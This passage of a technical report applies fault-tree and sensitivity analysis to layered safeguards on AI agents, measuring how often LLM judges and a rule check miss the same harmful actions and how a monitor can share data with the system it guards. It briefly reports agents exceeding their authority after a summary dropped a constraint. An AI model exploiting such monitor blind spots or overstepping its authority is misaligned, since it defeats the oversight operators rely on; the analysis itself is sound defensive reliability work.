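About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is not true at limited precision. More than one overlooked an arrangement in which three points lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail on 37 cases, and another program with the same mistake failed on all 37 of those cases. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so teaching at one of them can't explain the overlap.

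Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different programmers to make the same faults. They also hypothesize that common faults are more likely to survive testing. They caution that their experiment used one application and short programs, and they conclude that multiple versions may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that they are useless.

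Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that variation in difficulty is enough to produce overlapping failures. Suppose 10% of harmful changes are hard to detect, and each of two judges misses 70% of those and 3.3% of the rest. Suppose also that the judges err independently within each group.

```
Each judge's miss rate:  0.10 × 0.70  + 0.90 × 0.033  = 0.10
Both judges miss:        0.10 × 0.70² + 0.90 × 0.033² = 0.05
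```

Multiplying the overall miss rates gives 0.01, a fifth of the correct figure. In general, if two judges find the same changes hard, their joint miss rate is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across changes. The product is correct only if every change is equally hard.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that versions fail independently when the software must be extremely reliable. The question has become practical again because, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap enough to experiment with. If one model writes all the versions, they share a source as well as the problem they are written to solve.

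### Overlap between rules and judges

Yang measured the same effect in checks on agents, using 1,119 labelled actions. Of these, 560 should have been blocked, 379 were acceptable and 180 needed a warning. The rule check compared each action's text with 174 patterns. The four judges were GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

The table covers the 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. It counts a request for human review as a catch.

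| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% (43) |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% (49) |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7) |
| Rules and Haiku | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% (9) |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% (10) |

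Adding Sonnet as a third Claude judge helped very little. There were 29 actions that both Haiku and Opus missed. If Sonnet's errors had been independent of theirs, it would have missed about five of these, but it missed 26.

Yang also ran a judge from another company, a DeepSeek model, on 431 of the 560 actions. Its misses overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with each other. The rules' misses showed no clear connection with those of any judge, possibly because the rules match text and use no language model.

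### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare groups of checks with different miss rates, Yang converts each group's joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent checks, each with miss rate g, that would produce the same joint miss rate. Here g is the geometric mean of the group's individual miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of their product.

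```
Equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Haiku and Opus:  ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 1.32
Rules and Opus:  ln(0.0125) / ln(0.1188) = 2.06
```

Two checks score 2 when the chance that both miss equals the product of their individual miss rates. Haiku and Opus together are therefore worth about one and a third independent checks. When Yang counted requests for review as misses, every pair of judges scored between 1.22 and 1.44, while the rules paired with a judge scored between 1.86 and 2.09.

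The lowest possible score depends on the miss rates, so a high score can be misleading. Suppose one check misses 50% of harmful actions, another misses 5%, and the weaker check catches nothing that the stronger one misses. The joint miss rate is 5%, the same as for the stronger check alone, but the formula gives 1.62 layers. Yang therefore reports the minimum possible score beside each result. The minimum was between 1.02 and 1.17 for the pairs of judges, and between 1.01 and 1.09 for the rules with a judge.

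An independent check can also miss many harmful actions. One of Yang's three collections contained commands for cloud services, databases and software deployment, which the rules were not written to cover. The rule check missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions there, or 52.9%. It missed only about 6% in the other two collections, but its developers had tuned the rules on one of them and patched them after finding failures in the other. If two checks are independent and one misses half of the harmful actions, it will let through about half of those the other check misses.

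A check's own miss rate also doesn't measure what it adds to the other checks. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule check's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with reviews counted as misses, but they stopped nothing that had got past any group of three judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions, yet for each group of three judges, it caught two or three that the group had missed. A team choosing between two additional checks should therefore compare what each catches among the actions the existing checks miss.

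### Requests for human review

GPT-5.5 flagged 47 of the 560 actions for human review, far more than any other check did. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those flags count as catches, which would make it easily the most accurate judge, and 9.8% if they count as misses, which is close to the rates for Haiku and Opus.

Counting reviews as catches changed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in GPT-5.5's favour. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to the other three judges seemed to stop another 21 harmful actions, but GPT-5.5 blocked only 13 of them and flagged the other eight for review.

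The study had no human reviewers, so its results don't show which count is right. In a fault tree, the analyst can use the reviewers' error rate instead. If they wrongly approve 20% of the harmful actions sent to them, the effective miss rate of GPT-5.5 is 0.014 + 0.084 × 0.20 = 0.031.

### Why Yang did not establish independence

The rules and Opus had only seven joint misses. The 95% confidence interval for their joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the 1.4% expected if they missed independently.

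Before collecting the Claude judges' final verdicts, Yang set a criterion for accepting independence. The odds of a judge missing an action had to differ by less than a factor of two between actions that the rules missed and actions that they caught. None of the four pairs met this criterion, and three had too little data to meet it even if their misses had been perfectly independent. Yang rejected a looser criterion that all four pairs met, because a pair of judges whose errors were clearly related also met it.

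Results on another team's collection of risky shell commands were less favourable to the rules. Every check missed most of the commands, and the overlap between the rules' misses and a judge's was only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Much of that overlap came from commands that were hard for all the checks.

The reasons for the overlap between judges are also uncertain. Yang estimates that difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on which other checks are used to measure difficulty and whether reviews count as misses. The rest isn't necessarily due to a particular weakness the judges share, because the measure of difficulty is imperfect.

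Individual miss rates varied more than the pattern of overlap. One version of Sonnet missed 95 harmful actions and an older one missed 21, but the judges' misses still overlapped much more with each other than with the rules' misses. In 50 of 112 batches, the provider answered requests for one version of Opus with another. Yang found this by recording which model produced each response, and an analyst collecting miss rates would need to do the same.

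### Three ways to model dependence

An explicit event is the best choice when the analyst can name the cause and estimate its frequency, as with the provider outage M in the earlier calculation. The analyst can put the event beside the combination of independent failures, or repeat it under the same name below each affected component. Stamatelatos and colleagues find that repeating it often works better in complex systems. Either way, the shared cause appears in the cut sets, where engineers can see it and perhaps remove it.

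The beta factor is useful when similar components probably share causes that nobody can list, and there are no data on joint failures. β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the similar components. If each of n components fails with probability p:

```
P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n
```

Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three components that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion demands. If 1% of failures have a common cause, all three fail together about once in 100,000 demands, 10,000 times as often, and almost always because of the common cause.

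That 1% would be far too low for judges. If each judge misses 10% of harmful changes and both miss 5%, β is about 0.47. A β of 0.01 would give a joint miss rate of 1.1%, barely above the 1.0% expected if the judges failed independently. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend testing how much β affects the result when its value is a guess. For the database agent, raising the judges' β from 0.1 to 1 increases the expected number of top events from 0.22 to 0.75 a year.

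The formula suits components with similar failure rates, so it is a poor choice for a rule check paired with a judge. It also assumes that a common cause disables every component. Yang's three Claude judges did not fit that assumption, because all three missed the same 26 actions, but another 43 were each missed by only two. The Multiple Greek Letter and alpha-factor models distinguish common causes by how many components each one affects, but they need more data.

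Measured joint or conditional probabilities are preferable whenever the team can run the checks on the same test cases. For Haiku and Opus:

```
P(both miss) = P(Haiku misses) × P(Opus misses, given that Haiku missed)
             = 59/560 × 29/59
             = 0.052
```

Opus missed 10.5% of all the harmful actions but 49% of those that Haiku missed. To calculate these rates, the analyst needs each check's verdict on each action. Live logs often lack some of these verdicts, because a pipeline may stop as soon as one check blocks an action. The team can collect them all by running every check on every test case.

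Some studies report only φ, the correlation between two checks' misses. The analyst can still recover the joint miss rate from φ and the separate miss rates p₁ and p₂:

```
P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))
```

With Yang's median of 0.43 for pairs of judges and two miss rates of 0.10, the joint rate is about 0.049.

One tree can combine these treatments if each covers different causes. A joint miss rate from a test set covers wrong verdicts but usually not outages, so the outage M would remain a separate event. With a joint miss rate of 0.05 and an outage probability of 0.01, both judges fail to stop a change with probability 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005 = 0.0595. Adding a beta factor for wrong verdicts would count the judges' shared errors twice, because the joint miss rate already includes them.

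### Bounds without independence

When nobody knows how much the failures overlap, the individual probabilities still limit the answer.

| | All n components must fail (AND) | One failure is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible probability | The sum minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative | The largest individual probability |
| Highest possible probability | The smallest individual probability | The sum, up to a maximum of 1 |

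For the database agent, the probability that every check misses a harmful change lies between 0 and 0.10. With a million actions a year and the other inputs unchanged, the expected number of top events lies between 0.1 and 5.1. That range is too wide for most decisions, but it shows how much the baseline result depends on the assumption of independence. Measuring a joint miss rate of 0.05 for the two judges would reduce the maximum to 2.6.

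Assuming that layers fail independently can underestimate a system's safety. In the caregiving robot example, a failure of any one of three layers makes the robot unsafe. The layers fail with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, which add up to 0.23, so the robot is safe at least 77.0% of the time. It can't be safe more than 90% of the time, because one layer alone fails 10% of the time. The earlier calculation that assumed independence multiplied the separate success rates and gave 78.7%, close to the minimum, while the conditional rates gave 85.7%.

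Assuming independence was pessimistic for the robot because overlapping failures leave more occasions with no failure. It is optimistic for checks that must all miss a harmful change before it gets through, because overlap makes that more likely. For the two judges, overlapping misses let more harmful changes through, but overlapping false alarms block fewer legitimate ones. Two judges that each wrongly block 4% of legitimate changes together block 7.8% if their errors are independent, but only 4% if they always block the same ones.

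*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* also proposes a higher minimum that accounts for how often each pair of layers fails together. The formula gives a maximum instead, so analysts should not use it as a minimum. In the robot example it gives 0.830, but the paper's exact calculation from the same joint failure rates gives 0.826.

### The database agent with dependent judges

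The baseline tree gave the two judges a joint miss rate of 0.01. A rate of 0.05 is closer to what Yang found for Haiku and Opus. If the rule check remains independent of the judges, the calculation becomes:

```
Every check misses the change:  0.13 × 0.05 = 0.0065
No check stops the change:      0.002 + 0.0065 − (0.002 × 0.0065) = 0.008487
Top event:                      0.001 × 0.05 × 0.008487 = 4.24 × 10⁻⁷
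```

Five times as many harmful changes now get past all three checks. At a million actions a year, the expected number of top events rises from 0.165 to 0.424, and the probability of at least one rises from 15% to 35%. The expected number rises less than fivefold because the judges' overlap doesn't affect the configuration error that bypasses the checks.

The main route to the top event also changes. The bypass accounted for about 60% of the baseline risk, but it now accounts for 24%, and misses by all three checks account for the other 76%. An engineer who relied on the baseline would start with the bypass, although even removing it completely would now leave about three quarters of the risk. (The ranking of individual parameters changes too.)

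Other assumptions in the revised tree may also be too favourable. Each of the last three rows below changes one of these assumptions and keeps the joint judge miss rate at 0.05.

| Assumption | Expected top events per year |
|---|---|
| All checks are independent | 0.165 |
| The judges have a joint miss rate of 0.05 | 0.424 |
| The rule check also tends to miss the hard changes | 1.08 |
| The rule check misses 52.9% of harmful changes | 1.42 |
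| People fail to reverse 20% of the changes that every check missed | 1.40 |

The row on hard changes uses the earlier example, in which 10% of harmful changes are hard for the judges. It assumes that the rule check misses 40% of these and 10% of the others, so its overall miss rate is still 13%. A change subtle enough to get past three checks may also be difficult for engineers to notice, and the last row allows for this. The company could test this by including such changes in its recovery drills instead of using only dropped tables. None of these figures covers an attacker who looks for a change that every check will miss.

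### When a monitor can use the system's own data

A check can also depend on the system it monitors by using that system's data. In a Simplex architecture, a complex component does the main work, and a simpler, verifiable one monitors it and overrides it when necessary. Safety standards prohibit the monitor from using unverified machine-learning outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which the monitor could use them.

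Their example is a self-driving car with a machine-learning obstacle detector. A separate monitor uses laser measurements to find obstacles the detector has missed, and brakes for any it finds, even those in another lane. The car's machine-learning software also detects lane boundaries. If the monitor could use these boundaries, it would avoid some unnecessary braking.

Bansal and colleagues represent the software as a graph in which arrows show how a fault in one function can spread to another. The monitor may use a function's output if no path connects that function to the obstacle detector in either direction, as with lane detection. It may not use data from a function that feeds the detector, such as a preprocessing step, because one fault could then make both the detector and the monitor miss an obstacle. It also may not use output from functions that depend on the detector, because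 that would create a loop that the model can't represent.

Under this condition, the monitor still protects the car if the obstacle detector is the only function that fails. If lane detection fails as well, the monitor gives less protection than one that ignores lane data. Let f1 be the probability that a lane fault leads to unsafe driving by itself, f2 the probability that an uncorrected obstacle fault does, and f3 the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. When both functions have failed, the probability of unsafe driving is:

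```
No monitor:                    f1 + f2 − f1·f2
Monitor that uses lanes:       f1 + f2·f3·(1 − f1)
Monitor that ignores lanes:    f1
```

With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, these probabilities are 0.60, 0.36 and 0.20. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk because the original guarantee already does not cover a car with faulty lane detection.

The condition concerns only the paths in the graph. The analysis assumes that the sensors work, and the graph doesn't show whether two functions were trained on the same data. In the main tests, one end-to-end driving model provided both lane and obstacle detection, so an unusual scene might make both fail even though neither uses the other's output.

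The database agent has a similar problem if a judge reads the agent's summary of its instructions. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, agents often exceeded their authority after a summary had omitted a constraint. A judge reading the same summary could approve the forbidden change because it wouldn't see the constraint either. The judge should read the user's original instructions instead. It can also use a count of the affected rows if the count comes directly from the database.

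## Finding which parameters matter most

The "dominant parameter" in a fault tree can mean any of three things, and each may be a different parameter in the same tree.

| Question | Tools | Decision they support |
|---|---|---|
| Which event contributes most to the risk now? | Fussell-Vesely importance, risk reduction worth | What to improve |
| Which event would do the most damage if it became more likely? | Risk achievement worth, Birnbaum importance | What to protect |
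| Which unknown value makes the answer most uncertain? | Uncertainty propagation, Sobol indices | What to measure |

The brakes of a well-maintained car contribute little to its risk of an accident, because they almost never fail. They would rank near the bottom of a list of things to improve, but they still need servicing.

### Four importance measures

An importance measure ranks a basic event by its effect on, or share in, the top-event probability. Let Q be the top-event probability, Q(X=1) its value if basic event X always occurs, and Q(X=0) its value if X never occurs. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, give these formulas:

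```
Birnbaum importance    = Q(X=1) − Q(X=0)
Risk achievement worth = Q(X=1) / Q
Risk reduction worth   = Q / Q(X=0)
Fussell-Vesely         ≈ (sum of the probabilities of cut sets containing X) / Q
```

For the configuration error C, with the database agent's baseline values and independent checks:

```
Q      = 1.6487 × 10⁻⁷
Q(C=1) = 0.001 × 0.05 × 1      = 5.0 × 10⁻⁵
Q(C=0) = 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.0013 = 6.5 × 10⁻⁸

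Birnbaum importance    = 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ − 6.5 × 10⁻⁸    ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻⁵
Risk achievement worth = 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ / 1.6487 × 10⁻⁷ = 303
Risk reduction worth   = 1.6487 × 10⁻⁷ / 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ = 2.5
Fussell-Vesely         = 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ / 1.6487 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.61
```

The same calculation for every event gives:

| Basic event | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
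| A: agent proposes the change | 1.00 | Infinite | 1,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| B: people fail to reverse it | 1.00 | Infinite | 20 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| C: configuration error bypasses the checks | 0.61 | 2.5 | 303 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R: rule check misses it | 0.39 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| J1 or J2: one judge misses it | 0.39 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A and B have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1 because every cut set includes both. The column adds up to more than 1 because each cut set counts once for every event in it, so the values are not shares of the top-event probability. They approximate the effect of small changes. For example, reducing C's probability by 10% reduces the top-event probability by about 6%.

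B contributes more to the risk than C now, but the risk would rise more if C got worse. For B, people fail to reverse 1 harmful change in 20, so if they always failed, the risk would rise only by a factor of 20. The bypass, C, is rare now, but leaving it permanently open would raise the risk by a factor of 303. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) introduced risk reduction worth for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for directing maintenance and reliability work. By that reasoning, the company should improve its recovery procedures and put an alarm on the setting that bypasses the checks.

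The judges and the rule check have equal Fussell-Vesely importance because they appear in the same cut set. Losing a judge would be slightly worse than losing the rule check, because the judges currently miss fewer changes.

Risk reduction worth ranks parameters in the same order as Fussell-Vesely (FV). Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, give the conversion as 1/(1 − FV), which for C is 1/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.5. Both measures describe a perfect improvement, which is unachievable in practice. Nothing will reduce the agent's harmful proposals to zero, so A's infinite risk reduction worth does not justify spending the whole budget on the agent.

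### From events to things engineers can change

Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the top-event probability changes with one event's probability. It does not depend on that event's own probability, which Haugen and Rausand regard as a possible weakness. They also describe a good use for it, which is to start with rough estimates, calculate each event's importance, and then look for better data only on the events with high values.

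Engineers can also use the slope to calculate the effect of a setting they control. In the earlier example, someone leaves a debugging bypass on once every 5,000 hours, and an audit every 20 hours finds it. Each extra hour between audits raises C by 0.0001. Multiplying that by C's Birnbaum importance of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ gives an increase of 5 × 10⁻⁹ in the top-event probability, or 3% of the baseline. A team can compare that increase with the cost of an audit more easily than it can interpret the importance itself.

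Measures for single events can miss the importance of a group. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised this problem with the NRC in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). In the database tree, the risk achievement worth is 4.5 for one judge, 40 for both judges together, and 303 for all three checks together, the same as for the bypass. A policy that affects all the checks, such as letting actions through when the checks are overloaded, therefore needs its own calculation.

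The committee also objected that the thresholds for calling a component important are somewhat arbitrary. Some nuclear applications put a component in the top category if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeds 2, or if the first exceeds 0.1 or the second exceeds 100. A rule like this can sort the components of a power plant, but it would put every event in the database tree in the top category.

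The choice of threshold matters less in many hardware trees because, as Stamatelatos and colleagues report, importances tend to fall into groups that differ by orders of magnitude, so imprecise data rarely change the ranking. The database agent's ranking is more sensitive to the data. If C were 0.001 instead of 0.002, its Fussell-Vesely importance would fall to 0.44 and the checks would rank above it.

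### A ranking that reverses

The figures so far assume that the judges err independently. Using the joint miss rate of 0.05 from the previous section instead of 0.01 reverses the order of the improvements.

| Improvement | Reduction in top event, independent judges | Reduction, dependent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Halve C, the bypass | 30% | 12% |
| Halve R, the rule check's miss rate | 20% | 38% |
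| Halve one judge's miss rate | 20% | 0% to 76% |
| Halve A or B | 50% | 50% |

C and R have the same values in both columns. Only the assumption about the judges has changed, yet a team choosing between a configuration audit and better rules would choose the audit under independence and the rules under dependence. (All these reductions are for accidental faults, since an attacker who finds one route closed will try another.)

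The range for a judge is wide because its miss rate no longer determines what it contributes. Half of the changes that the first judge misses also get past the second. If retraining fixes only the misses that the second judge catches, the first judge's miss rate falls from 10% to 5% but the system is no safer. If retraining instead fixes only the misses that the judges share, the bypass is the only remaining route to the top event. Testing the first judge alone would show the same 5% miss rate in both cases.

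Risk achievement worth also becomes ambiguous, because "J1 = 1" can mean two things, and the analyst has to specify which. It can mean that the first judge is broken and approves everything. The second judge then still catches 90% of harmful changes, and the risk rises by a factor of only 1.8. It can also mean that the first judge is known to have missed a particular harmful change. That change is probably a hard one, so the second judge has an even chance of missing it, and the top event is 7.9 times as likely as for an average harmful change of the same kind.

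The judges' dependence raises the baseline risk as much as it would rise if C were 3.6 times as high, or if the rule check missed 65% of harmful changes instead of 13%. Wrongly assuming that the judges are independent therefore distorts the risk estimate as much as a large error in either of those values. This assumption is often wrong for other panels too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language models were so strongly correlated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges.

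A missing branch can have the same effect. Adding the provider outage M from the earlier example, with a probability of 0.01, lowers C's Fussell-Vesely importance from 0.61 to 0.44 and raises R's to 0.56, even when the verdicts are independent. An analyst should therefore recalculate the ranking under each plausible tree structure before spending much effort refining the numbers in one of them.

### One-at-a-time variation and tornado charts

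Importance measures set an event's probability to 0 or 1, or change it very slightly, but an analyst usually has a plausible range for it. One-at-a-time variation sets each input in turn to the low and high ends of its range and keeps the others at their baseline values. A tornado chart shows the results as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top.

For illustration, suppose that A and C could each be 10 times higher or lower than the baseline, B could be 3 times higher or lower, and each check's miss rate could be half or double. With a million actions a year and independent checks, the bars would have these ends:

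| Input | Range | Expected top events per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.016 to 1.65 |
| C | 0.0002 to 0.02 | 0.075 to 1.06 |
| B | 0.017 to 0.15 | 0.055 to 0.49 |
| R | 0.065 to 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| J1 or J2 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.23 |

The chart is easy to read, and any change in the result has an obvious cause. But it never shows the effect of two inputs being wrong together. If A, B and C are all at the high ends of their ranges, the expected number of top events is 32 a year, while adding up their separate effects would give 2.9. The inputs multiply each other, so each one has a larger effect when the others are high. Varying one input at a time can't reveal this interaction.

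*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem geometrically. If the possible values of three inputs form a cube with the baseline at its centre, one-at-a-time variation never leaves the sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of it. The equivalent sphere fills only 8% of the space with six inputs, as in the database tree, and 0.25% with ten. One-at-a-time variation therefore misses the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once.

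In a linear model, each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so one-at-a-time variation is adequate. But few models are linear. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that 61% used clearly nonlinear models, while about a third relied on one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. According to *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022), most applications still rely on it.

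The geometric argument needs some qualification for a fault tree, because the corner with 32 events a year may be very improbable. A method that weighted every corner equally would exaggerate the risk. The analyst needs to know how likely each combination is as well as what it would cause.

### Propagating uncertainty through the tree

Saltelli and colleagues distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is, from sensitivity analysis, which measures how much of that uncertainty comes from each input. Uncertainty analysis should come first. Of the papers they reviewed, 24 contained only an uncertainty analysis.

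In Monte Carlo propagation, the analyst gives each input a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the top-event probability, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The results form a distribution of the top-event probability. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe the lognormal as the usual choice of input distribution for fault trees. It suits quantities that an expert might know "to within a factor of 10", because its 95th percentile is the median multiplied by a number called the error factor, and its 5th percentile is the median divided by the same number.

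A single cut set with lognormal inputs needs no simulation. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add up. For {A, B, C}, with the baseline values as medians and error factors of 10, 3 and 10:

```
σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

A: σ = 1.40   σ² = 1.96   share = 1.96 / 4.36 = 45%
B: σ = 0.67   σ² = 0.45   share = 0.45 / 4.36 = 10%
C: σ = 1.40   σ² = 1.96   share = 1.96 / 4.36 = 45%
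        Total σ² = 4.36

Error factor of the cut set = e^(1.645 × √4.36) ≈ 31
```

The median probability of the cut set is 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, and its 95th percentile is 31 times the median. An analyst who multiplied the three 95th percentiles would get 300 times the median, because that calculation assumes all three estimates are far too low.

The mean is 8.9 × 10⁻⁷, nearly nine times the median, because a few very bad combinations pull it up. At a million actions a year, the same estimates imply 0.1 top events a year through the bypass if we use the medians and 0.89 if we use the mean. A company setting aside money for expected losses should use the mean, and a report that gives only one number should specify which it is.

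The shares show which parameters are most worth measuring. A and C each account for 45% of the uncertainty and B for only 10%, so more recovery drills would do little to narrow the estimate. Improving recovery is still worthwhile for reducing the risk, because B has a higher Fussell-Vesely importance than C.

### Sobol indices

Most models don't turn into a simple sum when the analyst takes logarithms. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of any model's output among its inputs, provided that the inputs are independent. For an output Y and an input X:

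```
First-order index = Var( mean of Y given X ) / Var(Y)
Total index       = Mean( variance of Y given every input except X ) / Var(Y)
```

The first-order index is the share of the variance that the analyst could expect to remove by learning the true value of X alone. The total index also includes every interaction between X and the other inputs. If an input's total index is close to zero, the analyst can fix that input at any plausible value. A large gap between the two indices means the input matters mainly in combination with others.

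The result depends on whether Y is the probability or its logarithm:

| Input to {A, B, C} | Share of log-variance | First-order index of the probability | Total index of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 8% | 87% |
| B | 10% | 1% | 36% |
| C | 45% | 8% | 87% |

On the logarithmic scale there are no interactions, and the shares sum to 100%. On the ordinary scale the first-order indices sum to only 16%, and interactions account for the rest, because the variance comes mostly from rare cases when several inputs are high together. The total indices sum to more than 100% because each interaction is counted once for every input involved.

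*A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance* (Iman and Hora, 1990) compares measures based on the variance of the top-event frequency, the variance of its logarithm, and shifts in its quantiles, and finds that each has advantages and disadvantages. Each parameter's share of the variance of the logarithm is easier to interpret when the question is whether the risk is nearer to one in a million or one in ten million. The ordinary variance gives more weight to the worst cases, but a few extreme simulation runs can determine the estimate.

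A first-order index also gives only the expected reduction in variance. If the company measured A precisely and found that it was 0.01, the 95th percentile of its distribution, the variance of the cut set's probability would rise by 83%. The measurement would still be useful, because it would show that the system was much more dangerous than previously thought.

Computing time is rarely an obstacle for fault trees. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) reports that a widely used design needs N(p + 2) model runs for p inputs and N samples. With 1,000 samples, the database tree's six inputs need 8,000 runs, which a laptop can finish in well under a second. The method becomes slow and expensive when each run is a live test of an agent.

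### How the results go wrong

The ranges are often the weakest part of a sensitivity analysis. If the analyst had given B an error factor of 10 instead of 3, each input would have accounted for a third of the log-variance. If C's error factor had been 3 instead of 10, its share would have fallen from 45% to 16%. An analyst who chooses a range without evidence is therefore partly choosing the ranking. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may "massage" the input ranges when an honest analysis gives an inconveniently wide result. Recording the source of each range, such as a confidence interval or a panel of experts, makes such changes easier to notice.

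Correlated inputs are another problem. A rushed release might make the agent more error-prone and also leave a bypass switched on, so A and C could both be high in the same month. If their logarithms had a correlation of 0.5, the error factor of the cut set would roughly double, from 31 to 63. The shares would also be harder to interpret, because part of the variance would come from A and C jointly, and there is no single correct way to divide it.

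Shared data also cause correlation. If the company has tested only one judge and uses the result for both, an error in that estimate affects J1 and J2 equally. In such cases, Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend coupled sampling, which means drawing one value and using it for both events. With a median miss rate of 0.10 and an error factor of 2, the 95th percentile of J1 × J2 is 0.027 with separate draws and 0.040 with a shared draw. Correlation from shared data is a different problem from judges missing the same actions, and a tree may need to allow for both.

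Finally, every simulation run uses the same tree. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a sensitivity analysis can find and what it can miss. It studies a pipeline that reads web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and extracts the hazard statements for a substance. Three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B) each read the same page, and a voter kept the statements that a majority reported. Each model ran ten times on each of nine substances.

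The analysis gave every failure probability as a range, reflecting different reasonable starting assumptions:

| Configuration | Probability of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Best model alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Middle model alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Majority vote, voter fails 0.1% of the time | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, voter fails 5% of the time | 8.3% to 10.8% |
| Majority vote, voter fails 0.1% of the time, maximum shared-cause setting | 3.6% to 7.2% |

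The voter's reliability mattered a great deal. A voter that failed on 5% of pages would erase most of voting's advantage over the middle model. The shared-cause setting seemed to matter little, partly because Tunctürk and colleagues defined it as a fraction of the best model's tiny failure probability, so even the maximum value could add only a few failures. The setting also doesn't cover causes shared by the two weaker models, which could lead them to outvote the best one.

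They also examined which gaps in the evidence made the result most uncertain. Letting the share of pages with a single hazard statement vary from 5% to 35%, instead of fixing it at 20%, widened the range for the voting system from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Uncertainty about the models accounted for 2.6 of those points, so testing the models further would narrow the range more than studying the mix of pages. But the calculation treated repeated runs on one substance as independent. When each substance was counted only once, the range widened to between 4.8% and 40.7%, and the voting system could no longer be distinguished from the best single model.

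The vote gave only one wrong answer in the tests. A server error had removed Gemini's response, so the voter kept a statement only if both remaining models reported it, and one of them omitted a statement. The model of the system did not include this two-model fallback, so varying the voter's failure probability or the shared-cause setting would not have revealed it. Tunctürk and colleagues found it by examining the failure.

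### Risk and the level of automation

All the methods above vary the inputs of a particular tree. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a measure for a broader design choice: how much a system may do without people. They write the expected loss per decision as a product. (L stands for the level of automation here, because A is already an event in the database tree.)

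```
Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure and L) × average loss when harm occurs
Elasticity    = percentage change in expected loss / percentage change in L
```

An elasticity of 2 would mean that a 1% increase in automation raises the expected loss by about 2%. The formula assumes that automation affects only whether a failure causes harm, not how often failures happen. In the database tree, the probability of failure corresponds to A, and the probability that a failure causes harm combines B with the bypass and the checks, which gives 0.05 × 0.0033, or about 0.00016.

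The level L runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three scores. Decision authority scores 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves and 1 if the system decides. The other two scores rise as people become less able to override the system and slower to detect its failures. Taking the highest score is meant to capture the weakest part of human oversight, but it means that any system that makes its own decisions scores 1, even if its operators can switch it off instantly.

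Srivastava and Sah illustrate the framework with Knight Capital, a US trading firm. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the firm incorrectly deployed new code in an order router, which triggered an old, defective function. On 1 August 2012, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million.

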